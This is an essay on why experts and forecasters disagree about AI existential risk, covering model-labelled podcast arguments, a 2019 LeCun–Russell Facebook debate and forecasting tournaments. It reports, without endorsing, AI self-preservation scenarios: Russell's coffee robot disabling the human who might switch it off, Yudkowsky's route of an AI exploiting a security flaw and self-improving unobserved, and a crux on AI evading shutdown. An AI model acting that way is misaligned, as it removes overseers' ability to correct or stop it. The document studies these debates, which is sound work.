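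The models then looked for the exact claims on which each contradictory pair conflicted. They labelled a conflict a root if it would remain after the others were settled. The table shows each type's share of the roots, with its share of all the premises in the arguments in brackets. The bracketed figure is roughly what we would expect if conflicts fell on premises at random.

| Type of conflict | Existential risk | Jobs | AI companionship |
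|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Factual | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.6%) |
| Definitional | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |

About two-thirds of the root conflicts over existential risk concerned causes or forecasts, and only 15% concerned values or definitions. For AI companionship, values and definitions made up 40%, though causal conflicts were still the largest group. The contrast is suggestive but weakly supported, because the companionship debate had only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, and its excess of value and definitional conflicts over the random share is not statistically significant.

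If people keep their values to themselves, a method based on what they say would miss moral conflict. Koçak and colleagues reply that their models recover unstated values, and that an adversarial collaboration, which gave opponents months to bring out hidden values, reached a similar diagnosis. The companionship results also support their case by showing that the method can detect value conflicts. An earlier version of *Why They Disagree* covered only existential risk and jobs, and reported no significant moral disagreement in either.

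The low factual share is harder to interpret. The models recorded a conflict only where two guests made incompatible claims about the same thing. If one guest talks about bioweapons and the other about software bugs, the models record no factual conflict, but the guests may still disagree about the facts. And at 19.0%, the factual share is still larger than the share for values.

Chains of premises also help to explain how Nadia and Tom can be so far apart without one big disagreement. The median chain in the podcast had five premises. Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps, and Nadia and Tom each assign one probability to all five, assuming for each step that the earlier ones have happened. Nadia reaches her 25% by giving each step about 76% (0.76⁵ ≈ 0.25), and Tom reaches his 0.1% by giving each about 25% (0.25⁵ ≈ 0.001). If they came to agree on 50% for one step, Nadia would be at about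 17% and Tom at 0.2%. Real arguments don't divide so evenly, and a catastrophe with several possible routes is more likely than any single chain implies. Still, a thread that settles one point at a time may make progress that barely changes anyone's final estimate.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy

One of the pairs compared was Yann LeCun and Yampolskiy. LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told Fridman that the catastrophic risks are overstated and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. Yampolskiy concluded that controlling a superintelligence is impossible in the long run, like building a perpetual motion machine. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable. The models found seven conflicts between their positions and classed three as roots.

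The most important underlying disagreement is about whether AI's abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. LeCun expects systems as clever as a cat first, with engineers adding guardrails at every stage. He compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe by refining it over decades. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving until they rewrite their own code, after which he thinks nobody can guarantee anything about them. Four of the other conflicts follow from this one, including whether engineers can build in obedience and whether better systems are also safer.

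The other two roots are about whether people can recover from failure. LeCun thinks that many groups will build AI at once, so good systems can be used against rogue ones. He also thinks that people have always found countermeasures to new technology. Yampolskiy answers both points with the same premise, that an existential catastrophe allows no second chance. The models counted these as separate roots, one causal and one factual, but they look like a single dispute. The "factual" label is also too strong, because nobody can look up whether a historical pattern will hold for a new kind of danger.

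More than half of LeCun's 15 premises had no opposing claim in this comparison. One of these unopposed premises was that the desire to dominate is hardwired into social species and that nobody has much reason to build it into a machine. Yampolskiy may well have an answer, but the argument the models compared did not include one.

The two conclusions are also less directly opposed than they seem. No engineer can guarantee that an airliner will never crash, yet most people think the risk of flying is manageable. Yampolskiy's premise about second chances is meant to rule out that comparison, and it is a good reason to demand a much lower risk. But neither man's listed premises include a figure for how low the risk must be, which is partly a question of values.

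Another pair disagreed about what counts as evidence. The investor Marc Andreessen argued that claims about AI destroying humanity are untestable, and that they contradict themselves by describing machines clever enough to end the world but foolish enough to blindly follow a badly worded rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for many years, described a specific route to disaster in which an AI finds a security flaw, moves to computers that nobody is watching closely and improves itself there. The models labelled the root conflicts "factual" and "causal". The researchers observe that the dispute is partly about what kind of claim is admissible, and acknowledge that their five types have no separate place for this. New evidence may not help much if one person does not accept that kind of evidence.

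### How far the transcripts can be trusted

The labels come from models that do not always agree. On existential risk, DeepSeek and Claude found the same conflict 74.2% of the time and agreed on exactly which premises were involved 59.9% of the time. When they found the same conflict, they classified it as the same type 84.6% of the time. The students checked the extraction of arguments but not this later comparison.

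The models may also make guests' arguments stronger than they were. They assume that every guest has a coherent argument, which produces something like a steel man, and a model trained on a lot of text about AI risk may fill a gap with the standard argument when the guest had something vaguer in mind. The finding that people mostly disagree about causes and forecasts might therefore describe tidied-up versions of what they think.

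The pairs can also match guests who spoke years apart. The comparison on jobs matched episode 54 with episode 367, and a guest from 2018 can be paired with one from 2026, who had seen very different AI systems. Some of the conflicts over forecasts might disappear if both guests spoke today.

Podcast guests also differ from people in threads. They have hours to explain themselves, no opponent in the room and no votes to win, so they probably argue better than the average commenter. Even experts may not know the other side's case. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many are highly skilled in machine learning but have had limited exposure to AI safety. Some disagreement may therefore come from unfamiliarity, which reading could reduce. Researchers who worry about AI risk can likewise be unfamiliar with the sceptical case. According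 to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), sceptics have mostly made that case in blog posts, opinion pieces and social media, and academics have paid it much less attention. Anyone looking for the best sceptical argument therefore has to search where weak ones are also easy to find.

### A Facebook thread about coffee

Podcast guests do not have to answer their opponents, but people in a thread can be challenged directly, as some of the same people were on Facebook in September 2019. LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, posted *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article he had written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador, and several well-known researchers argued about it in the comments. The article argues that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate, that humans have this drive because they evolved as primates, and that AI systems,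 which did not evolve, will have whatever goals people give them. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many members worry about AI, reproduces the exchange.

A commenter named Elliot Olds asked LeCun about instrumental convergence, which the article had not addressed. This is the idea that most goals give a system reason to seek resources and avoid shutdown. Olds wrote that an AI told to make money on the stock market would resist being switched off because it can't make money while it is off. Olds had never seen LeCun answer this directly.

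Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, illustrated the point with a toy problem. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the robot will necessarily press the button, without any hatred or survival instinct.

A little arithmetic shows what the others disputed. Let the coffee be worth 1, and let *p* be the chance that the human switches the robot off before it delivers. If the robot leaves the button alone, it can expect 1 − *p*. If it presses, it can expect 1 − *r* − *k*, where *r* is the chance that pressing backfires and *k* is any penalty its designers have attached to harming people. So it presses if

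*p* > *r* + *k*.

In Russell's example, *r* and *k* are both zero, so any chance of being switched off is enough to make the robot disable its off switch. Zador and LeCun found no mistake in Russell's mathematics, but they disputed these values. Zador objected that *r* would be large because people would retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. LeCun objected that *k* would be large because engineers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards, which he compared to building cars without brakes.

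Russell had written that his point could not be addressed because it was "a simple mathematical observation". That was true of the toy problem, but LeCun and Zador were talking about machines people would actually build. Russell answered Zador by asking sarcastically whether 2 + 2 is no longer 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. For several posts, each side defended claims that the other had not really attacked.

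LeCun also misdescribed Russell's position at least once. Russell had written that the dangerous behaviour has nothing to do with giving machines emotions such as a wish to survive. LeCun replied that it was "completely missing the point" to argue that such emotions would inevitably lead to danger, which was close to the opposite of what Russell had said. The thread was civil by the standards of r/aiwars but not especially friendly. LeCun had earlier complained that Russell called him stupid in a magazine interview.

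The argument improved when Richard Mallah explained why *k* might be too small. He pointed out that designers can't list every harm in advance, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough. Russell added that this was already happening, since social media companies had built systems to maximise clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Like Nadia and Tom, they agreed on the fact but disagreed about what it showed. Russell took it as proof that a company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system, while LeCun took it as proof that people notice such mistakes and correct them.

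Yoshua Bengio, who later led the International AI Safety Report, did the most to advance the discussion. He first asked LeCun to respond to Russell's example, and LeCun gave five numbered replies. Bengio then summarised both sides. Zador agreed with much of the summary, and LeCun offered two corrections. One was that the defensive AI systems he had in mind would act like police with authority only over other AI systems, whereas Bengio had described military robots. This is faithful reformulation working as it should, with the person described able to correct the summary.

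Several participants conceded points, though nobody said they had changed their mind on the main question. Zador accepted that aligning AI with human values is important and unsolved. LeCun accepted that designing good objectives is hard and that there would be mistakes. Bengio accepted that people have more control over a machine's objectives than over another person's. Russell conceded the least, little more than that it was fortunate that Facebook could change its objective.

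Some points got no answer. LeCun wrote that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell replied with climate change, which nobody designed and which he said many regard as an existential or near-existential threat. LeCun did not mention it again. His claim was already hard to reconcile with his earlier statement that failures to control companies and governments were a more immediate existential threat than AI. Nobody pressed him on his claim that engineers could always add new terms to a machine's objective. That works only if the machine lets them, and a system that resists being switched off might also resist being changed. Bengio came closest when he suggested that a cleverer AI might foil such attempts, and LeCun answered that equally powerful AI systems could set the objectives.

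LeCun also argued in 2019 that autonomous AI systems did not exist and that nobody had a good design for one, so he compared the debate to arguing about the sex of angels. Companies did not yet sell AI agents that work through long tasks on their own.

Near the end, LeCun listed what he thought both sides accepted. Nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed objective, so people must be able to update objectives, must do so when something goes wrong, and should have an easy way to do it. He suggested that they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system whose objective is bad, impossible to modify and backed by enough power to threaten humanity. Russell does not reply to this list in the collected version. Bengio agreed with LeCun's general point but worried that as systems become more powerful, mistakes will do more harm and leave less time to react. This is close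 to the main root of the disagreement that the models later found between LeCun and Yampolskiy.

Bengio suggested another source of the disagreement, which nobody took up. He wrote that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the alignment problem and Russell was not. The figure was Bengio's guess, since neither side had given one. It would leave a 0.1% chance of failure, which is Tom's number. Two people could agree on that probability and still disagree about whether it is tolerable, and no forecast or experiment would settle that disagreement.

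One thread is very little evidence, and this one is unusual because it included leading researchers and a respected participant who stopped to summarise both sides. The person who copied it to LessWrong did so partly because they admired how the participants had behaved. A reader there still called a Facebook thread "a terrible format for a public debate", and said they would never have found it without the copy. LeCun does not seem to have changed his view much. In 2019 he wrote that a machine built to neutralise a rogue superintelligence would win every time, and years later he told Fridman that good AI systems could be used against rogue ones.

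## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: four months of paid argument

LeCun, Russell and the others argued on Facebook without defining an existential threat, and mostly without giving probabilities. In June 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use forecasts, began a tournament that addressed both problems. Over about four months, 169 people forecast dangers to humanity, explained their forecasts and tried to change one another's minds, and they could earn money for doing this well.

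The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts, though some summaries swap the two figures. The tournament's full report lists 80 experts: 32 in AI, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk, 9 in climate and 15 who study long-run risks in general.

### Stages, definitions and prizes

Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, described it in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next the organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. In the last stage each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants wrote down their reasons at every stage, producing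 more than five million words.

The organisers spent about six months on definitions. "Extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive, and "catastrophe" meant that at least a tenth of the world's population died within five years. Neither is the same as an existential catastrophe. For example, a permanent collapse of civilisation that left a million people alive would not count as extinction.

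Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the prizes for persuasion depended on those votes. For questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030, the institute set money aside and promised to pay it out under a proper scoring rule, which gives people their best expected score when they report what they really believe. Under one common rule, the penalty is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and reports 70% can expect a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% raises the expected penalty to 0.25.

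Forecasters can't be paid for correctly predicting extinction. So for the distant questions, the organisers asked people for their own forecasts without a reward, then paid them for predicting the other superforecasters' and experts' answers. Karger's team had tested this method, called reciprocal scoring, on short-run questions with 1,500 members of the public. People paid to predict superforecasters' answers did about as well as people paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people paid for neither. It is unknown whether the method helps with questions about 2100.

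### The gap at the start and at the end

These are the median forecasts for 2100. The expert forecasts in each row come from specialists in that field, except in the all-causes row, which covers every expert.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI, opening forecast | 0.5% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI, closing forecast | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI, closing forecast | 2.13% | 12% |
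| Extinction caused by nuclear war, closing forecast | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, closing forecast | about 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Extinction from any cause, closing forecast | 1% | 6% |

The two groups agreed about risks such as asteroid impacts, which can be estimated from the geological record, so the experts were not simply more alarmed about everything.

On AI, the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' medians narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the two groups didn't move towards each other. The experts' median halved, while the superforecasters' fell slightly, moving a little further from the experts' starting figure. The experts' median was still 8 times the superforecasters' at the end, down from 12 times at the start.

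Karger advised against making much of even this narrowing. It is statistically significant by the usual test, but that test treats forecasts as independent, and the participants had been talking to one another for months. News during the tournament may also have changed their forecasts. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and if the more worried experts were likelier to leave, the median would drop without anyone changing their mind. Karger's impression was that those who stayed changed their views little and that those who left would not have changed theirs much either.

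In their journal article on the tournament, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views.

There is also some doubt about what a figure like 0.38% means. The institute put the same extinction questions to several hundred members of the public, and their median for extinction by AI was 2%, between the medians of the tournament's two groups. When the researchers showed them a list of unlikely events with known probabilities, such as death by lightning, and asked again, the median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. Some people just picked the lowest number on the list, so the second figure may be no better than the first. At the time of the interview, nobody had tried this on the superforecasters or the experts. They are more used to probabilities and would presumably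 shift less, but even a much smaller shift could be larger than the gap between the two groups.

### What they disagreed about

The two groups had fairly similar expectations of what AI would be able to do. The experts' median date for advanced AI, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The experts expected an AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters expected this by 2050.

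AI experts and superforecasters were much further apart on what would follow. The experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. According to Karger, the worried participants expected progress to continue, doubted that engineers would manage to give AI systems human values, and thought people would deploy powerful systems anyway. The others expected technical or legal limits to slow progress and thought people would decline to use obviously risky systems. Some teams also pointed out that it would be hard to kill nearly everyone, including people on remote islands who pose no threat to any machine.

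A survey after the tournament asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can cheaply replace human labour across the board, exists by 2070. Given that, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. A sixfold gap remained, so most of the dispute was over what AGI would do rather than whether it would arrive.

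The groups were closer on priorities. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both gave AI the largest share. Karger suggested that people who differ tenfold on a probability might still support the same rules, such as making developers liable for harm. The tournament included no questions about particular laws, so its results don't show how far that agreement goes.

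### Why so little changed

The quality of the discussion is an obvious possible explanation. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote an account quoted at length in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023). The tournament had 59 questions, and the organisers asked everyone to concentrate on at least 15, preferably more. McCluskey would have replaced most of them with a few questions central to the disagreement, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he saw only some of the teams. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who couldn't see how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. After McCluskey pointed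 him to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work, the man came to think the problem might be solvable, though he probably had other doubts that they never discussed.

A sceptical participant made the opposite complaint, that most of the worried people understood machine learning only superficially. Another wrote that only about a third of the team had joined the discussion.

Karger read many of the exchanges as they happened and thought some were excellent, while others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In a typical unproductive exchange, an expert would cite the philosopher Toby Ord's published estimates, and a superforecaster would answer that this was just one philosopher's opinion. Karger also said that critics can always claim participants should have tried harder, and that these participants had put in more effort than those in any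 earlier study of the subject. That is a fair reply, though their effort may still not have been enough.

The format was also more like an online thread than its prizes and stages suggest. Participants typed comments to one another on a website for months, with no set meetings and no moderator to identify where two people disagreed. Karger later listed more structure and fewer questions among the changes he would make. The tournament is therefore good evidence that money, fixed definitions and skilled participants do not by themselves produce agreement on AI risk, but weaker evidence about formats that guide the discussion.

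Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation in the journal article. The participants' failure to change their forecasts would be puzzling if they were ideal Bayesian reasoners, but less so if they were ordinary people who looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely on questions where nobody would ever prove them wrong. The article supports this with two findings. The people most convinced of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

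The pattern in their forecasts could be reasonable, though, because someone who thinks AI will become dangerous late and suddenly should give ordinary short-run forecasts and alarming long-run ones. The overestimates are harder to justify, and they mean that some participants were wrong about each other as well as divided about AI. But neither finding is about the sceptics, so the two can't fully explain why the sides failed to converge. Both sides may also have been rational. Sethi and Yildiz's model shows how honest people with different, hidden priors can talk at length and stay about as far apart as they began.

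Karger called the experts a convenience sample, and their 3% estimate should not be taken as the opinion of AI researchers in general. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people treat existential risk as a priority. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't join the tournament because they didn't think the risks were real.

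### How the forecasts fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. (The larger total apparently counts each date on a question separately.) The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The institute compared their probabilities with the results on four tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Two writers on AI risk had also made a bet about the Olympiad.

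| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. This favours the experts, but the same improvement in AI models lies behind all four results, so the weight of the evidence is probably much closer to that of a single question than to that of four independent ones. If the results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1. The experts were also closer on the cost of training the largest AI model. Their median for 2024 was $65 million and the superforecasters' was $35 million, and by 2023 a leak had already put the cost of GPT-4 at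 $63 million.

Climate technology, unlike AI, progressed more slowly than forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both fields, experts had expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Perhaps specialists tend to overestimate the pace of their own field, and AI happened to move that fast.

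Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. A random member of the best group would beat a random member of the worst only about 55% of the time. Both groups beat the Forecasting Research Institute's comparison sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

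Simple rules, such as predicting no change or extending the current trend, did at least as well as individual participants, partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the "no change" rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. Pooling forecasts therefore helped even though the forecasters had not persuaded one another. Their lack of agreement may even have made pooling more useful, because a median gains most when people's errors differ.

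### Why accuracy can't pick the winner

The institute tested whether short-run forecasting accuracy could help settle the dispute between the two camps about 2100. It divided participants into quarters by their short-run accuracy and compared their views on long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried than the least accurate.

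With 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction, so the study could easily miss a true correlation of 0.1. But a correlation that weak would explain about 1% of the variation in people's views on risk, and would help little in choosing between 0.38% and 3%.

Track records don't settle the dispute here, mainly because a resolved question favours one camp only if the camps gave it different probabilities. If Nadia and Tom had both given an Olympiad gold a 5% chance, the gold would surprise them equally and they would still disagree. Similarly, when Karger's team compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, their short-run forecasts hardly differed. Karger compared this to standing near the start of a curve that might be flat or exponential, where the two look alike. Before the results came in, he had predicted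 that they would be muddy for this reason.

The experts' better record on AI benchmarks is a reason to trust them more on how fast AI will improve, but it doesn't solve the problem. The survey question about AGI suggests that even if experts and superforecasters agreed on the pace of progress, the experts' estimate of extinction risk would still be six times as high.

Waiting until 2100 wouldn't do much to settle the disagreement either. The experts' median forecast implies a 97% chance that AI will not have caused extinction by then, and the superforecasters' implies a 99.62% chance. Survival would therefore favour the superforecasters by 0.9962 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.03 to 1, which is almost no evidence. Extinction would favour the experts by about 8 to 1, but nobody would be left to use that evidence.

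A few questions due in 2030 should be more informative. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, a bigger ratio than any of the four AI results above, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1. Even a yes would mostly be evidence about when AGI arrives. In a later Forecasting Research Institute project with 22 people chosen for their opposing views on AI, even the best short-term question was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap between the two sides.

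### What has moved forecasters since

Participants stopped revising their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. GPT-4 followed in March 2023. In May the institute asked a few of the forecasters again, and according to Astral Codex Ten they had mostly kept their views. Over roughly the same period, the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, rose from 6% to 15%. Anyone can join Metaculus, and new users may account for part of that rise.

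Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, changed his estimate more after reading the tournament's results than most participants had during it. He had put the chance of extinction by AI at 33%. After seeing that two groups of able people gave far lower numbers, he came down to between 20% and 25% and said he could go no lower. He gave more weight to their disagreement with him than to their reasons, which he thought poor. This is closer to what Aumann's theorem describes than anything the participants did with each other's numbers, but still far from it.

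Alexander thought some of the forecasts were already out of date. To pass the tournament's version of the Turing test, a machine had to be mistaken for a person. The superforecasters expected an AI to do this in 2060 and the experts in 2045, but in 2023 he judged GPT-4 to be very close. He doubted that such surprises would lead the two groups to agree. He argued that the main lesson since 2022 was that powerful AI might arrive sooner, but most participants already expected AGI by 2100 and disagreed about whether it would then cause a catastrophe.

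The sceptics may have revised their dates since, because they had given the Olympiad gold only a 2.3% chance, but nobody seems to have asked them all again. Their own answers suggest that accepting AGI is close wouldn't bring them round on the danger. If everyone became certain of AGI by 2070 and revised as they said they would, the superforecasters' estimate of the risk would rise from 0.38% to 1% and the experts' from 3% to 6%. The gap would grow from 2.6 percentage points to 5, although the ratio would shrink a little. Those answers may be out of date, since AGI within a few years would leave much less time to make it safe than AGI in 2070, and a superforecaster might put that risk well above 1%.

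Finding out requires asking the same people the same questions more than once. In 2025 the institute announced a panel that would do this by repeatedly asking experts about AI progress, which avoids a problem with Metaculus, where the forecasters change over time. A panel that also included sceptical superforecasters, and asked about extinction as well as progress, could show whether the shocks of the past few years have changed people's views more than four months of argument did.

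## An adversarial collaboration between people worried and unworried about AI

Critics could still say that the two sides in the 2022 tournament had failed to agree because they had argued badly. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people, a team of moderators and one main question. It used adversarial collaboration, a method from psychology that some researchers there use to settle disputes with each other.

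### Kahneman's method and its record

Rival scientists usually run separate studies and then criticise each other's in print. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wanted them to agree on how to test their competing predictions and then run the studies together. In 2003 he argued that this would bring research closer to "the ideal of science as a cumulative social product." Some projects add a neutral arbiter.

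*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports a survey of people who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. The researchers contacted 87 participants in 18 projects and received replies from 29, who had worked on 13 of the projects. Most respondents had found the work harder than an ordinary collaboration but thought the results were better. Asked whether either side had changed its beliefs, 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% gave a complicated answer.

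Several comments describe people coming to agree more about reasons than about conclusions. One participant said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider." Another said the studies had shown when each side's intuition holds. A third had found that one of their own team's analytical choices partly explained why its results contradicted its rivals'.

Everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project, though Isch and colleagues knew of one pair of rivals who had given up and published separately. The share who changed their beliefs is therefore probably below 34% among everyone who has tried the method.

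A joint study can also show that what looked like one dispute was several. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, rigidity-of-extremes, or symmetry*, Bowes and colleagues (2025) tested whether people on the political right, people at both extremes, or neither group are slower to update their beliefs on evidence. They ran two studies with 6,181 people in the United States and concluded, in the words of the paper's subtitle, that "the answer depends on the question."

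Nadia and Tom can't design the kind of decisive joint test that Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, because no experiment will show whether AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute therefore asked its participants to look instead for questions that would have answers by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100.

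### Eight weeks of moderated argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project in full. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all taken part in the 2022 tournament, where they put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% and explained their forecasts well. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put that chance above 10%.

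The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population stays below a million, for at least a million years.

Most of the discussion took place on an online forum. Moderators started threads on the main disagreements and stepped in a few times when the tone became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other side. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Staff moderated about 35 of these calls. The institute paid participants by the hour. The median sceptic worked 80 hours, and the median worried participant worked 31.

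The sceptics read a series of essays on why AI might transform the century, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy (the foundation that funded the project) and a British government research agency. The worried group had no equivalent preparation in the sceptics' arguments.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median | Average | Range |
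|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried group, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Worried group, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Nadia's and Tom's forecasts are the two groups' starting medians. In odds, the gap between the groups shrank from a factor of 333 to about 208. It isn't clear that the sceptics moved towards the other side, since their median rose while their average fell. Five of them raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typo.

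Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to react. Three of the six gave that reaction as their reason, including one who went from 60% to 30%. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI "takeover" that people survive, and one gave no reason. So argument may account for very little of the fall from 25% to 20%. A comparison group of worried people who did not take part in the project would have shown how much the news alone changed forecasts.

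The strict definition of catastrophe explains only part of the gap. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median worried participant put the chance at 32% and the median sceptic at 1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The two sides might not have engaged with each other properly, might expect different things before 2030, might expect different things later, or might disagree about matters well beyond AI.

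### Whether the two sides understood each other

At the end, the institute asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The worried participants described the sceptical case much as sceptics did. Both groups wrote that extinction would take many unlikely steps, that killing everyone is hard, that the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical and that people would probably bring a dangerous AI under control. The sceptics likewise gave the worried side's arguments that progress had been faster than predicted, that aligning AI with human values is technically hard, that past frequencies are a poor guide to something unprecedented and that developers have incentives to be careless.

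A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's Effective Altruism Forum post about the project noticed that the sceptics' summary left out one of the worried group's arguments, that humanity's survival would require many things to go right, some of them unlikely. Sceptics were also much more likely to credit the other side with the argument that a terrible outcome deserves caution even if it is improbable. Someone who puts the risk at 25% hardly needs that argument, which suits people who think the risk is small.

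The researchers judged whether the summaries matched, and did not ask participants whether the other side had understood them. Some participants complained that it had not. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 worried participants said they were satisfied with the other group, while one sceptic and three worried participants were dissatisfied. The evidence that each side could faithfully restate the other's case is therefore incomplete. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against poor engagement "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion, and "moderate" seems the better word. Still, ignorance of the other side's case is now a weak explanation for a gap this wide.

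### Cruxes as forecasting questions

In this project, a crux is a question that will resolve soon and whose answer would change someone's probability of catastrophe. Staff and participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The institute turned 33 of them into precise questions, and people spent about ten minutes on each. It also asked for about an hour's work on each of four more carefully worded questions.

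For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers could then calculate the chance of catastrophe if the event did not happen, because a consistent person's two conditional estimates, weighted by the event's probability, must average to their current estimate of the risk. The table shows some of the results, with the worried group's median first in each cell and the sceptics' second.

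| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Risk of catastrophe if it happens | Risk if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | 32.4% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 16.7% / 0.02% |
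| Two major powers spend a year in a declared war | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% | 18.9% / 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.1% | 25% / 0.1% |

Each figure is a separate median, so no row describes one consistent person.

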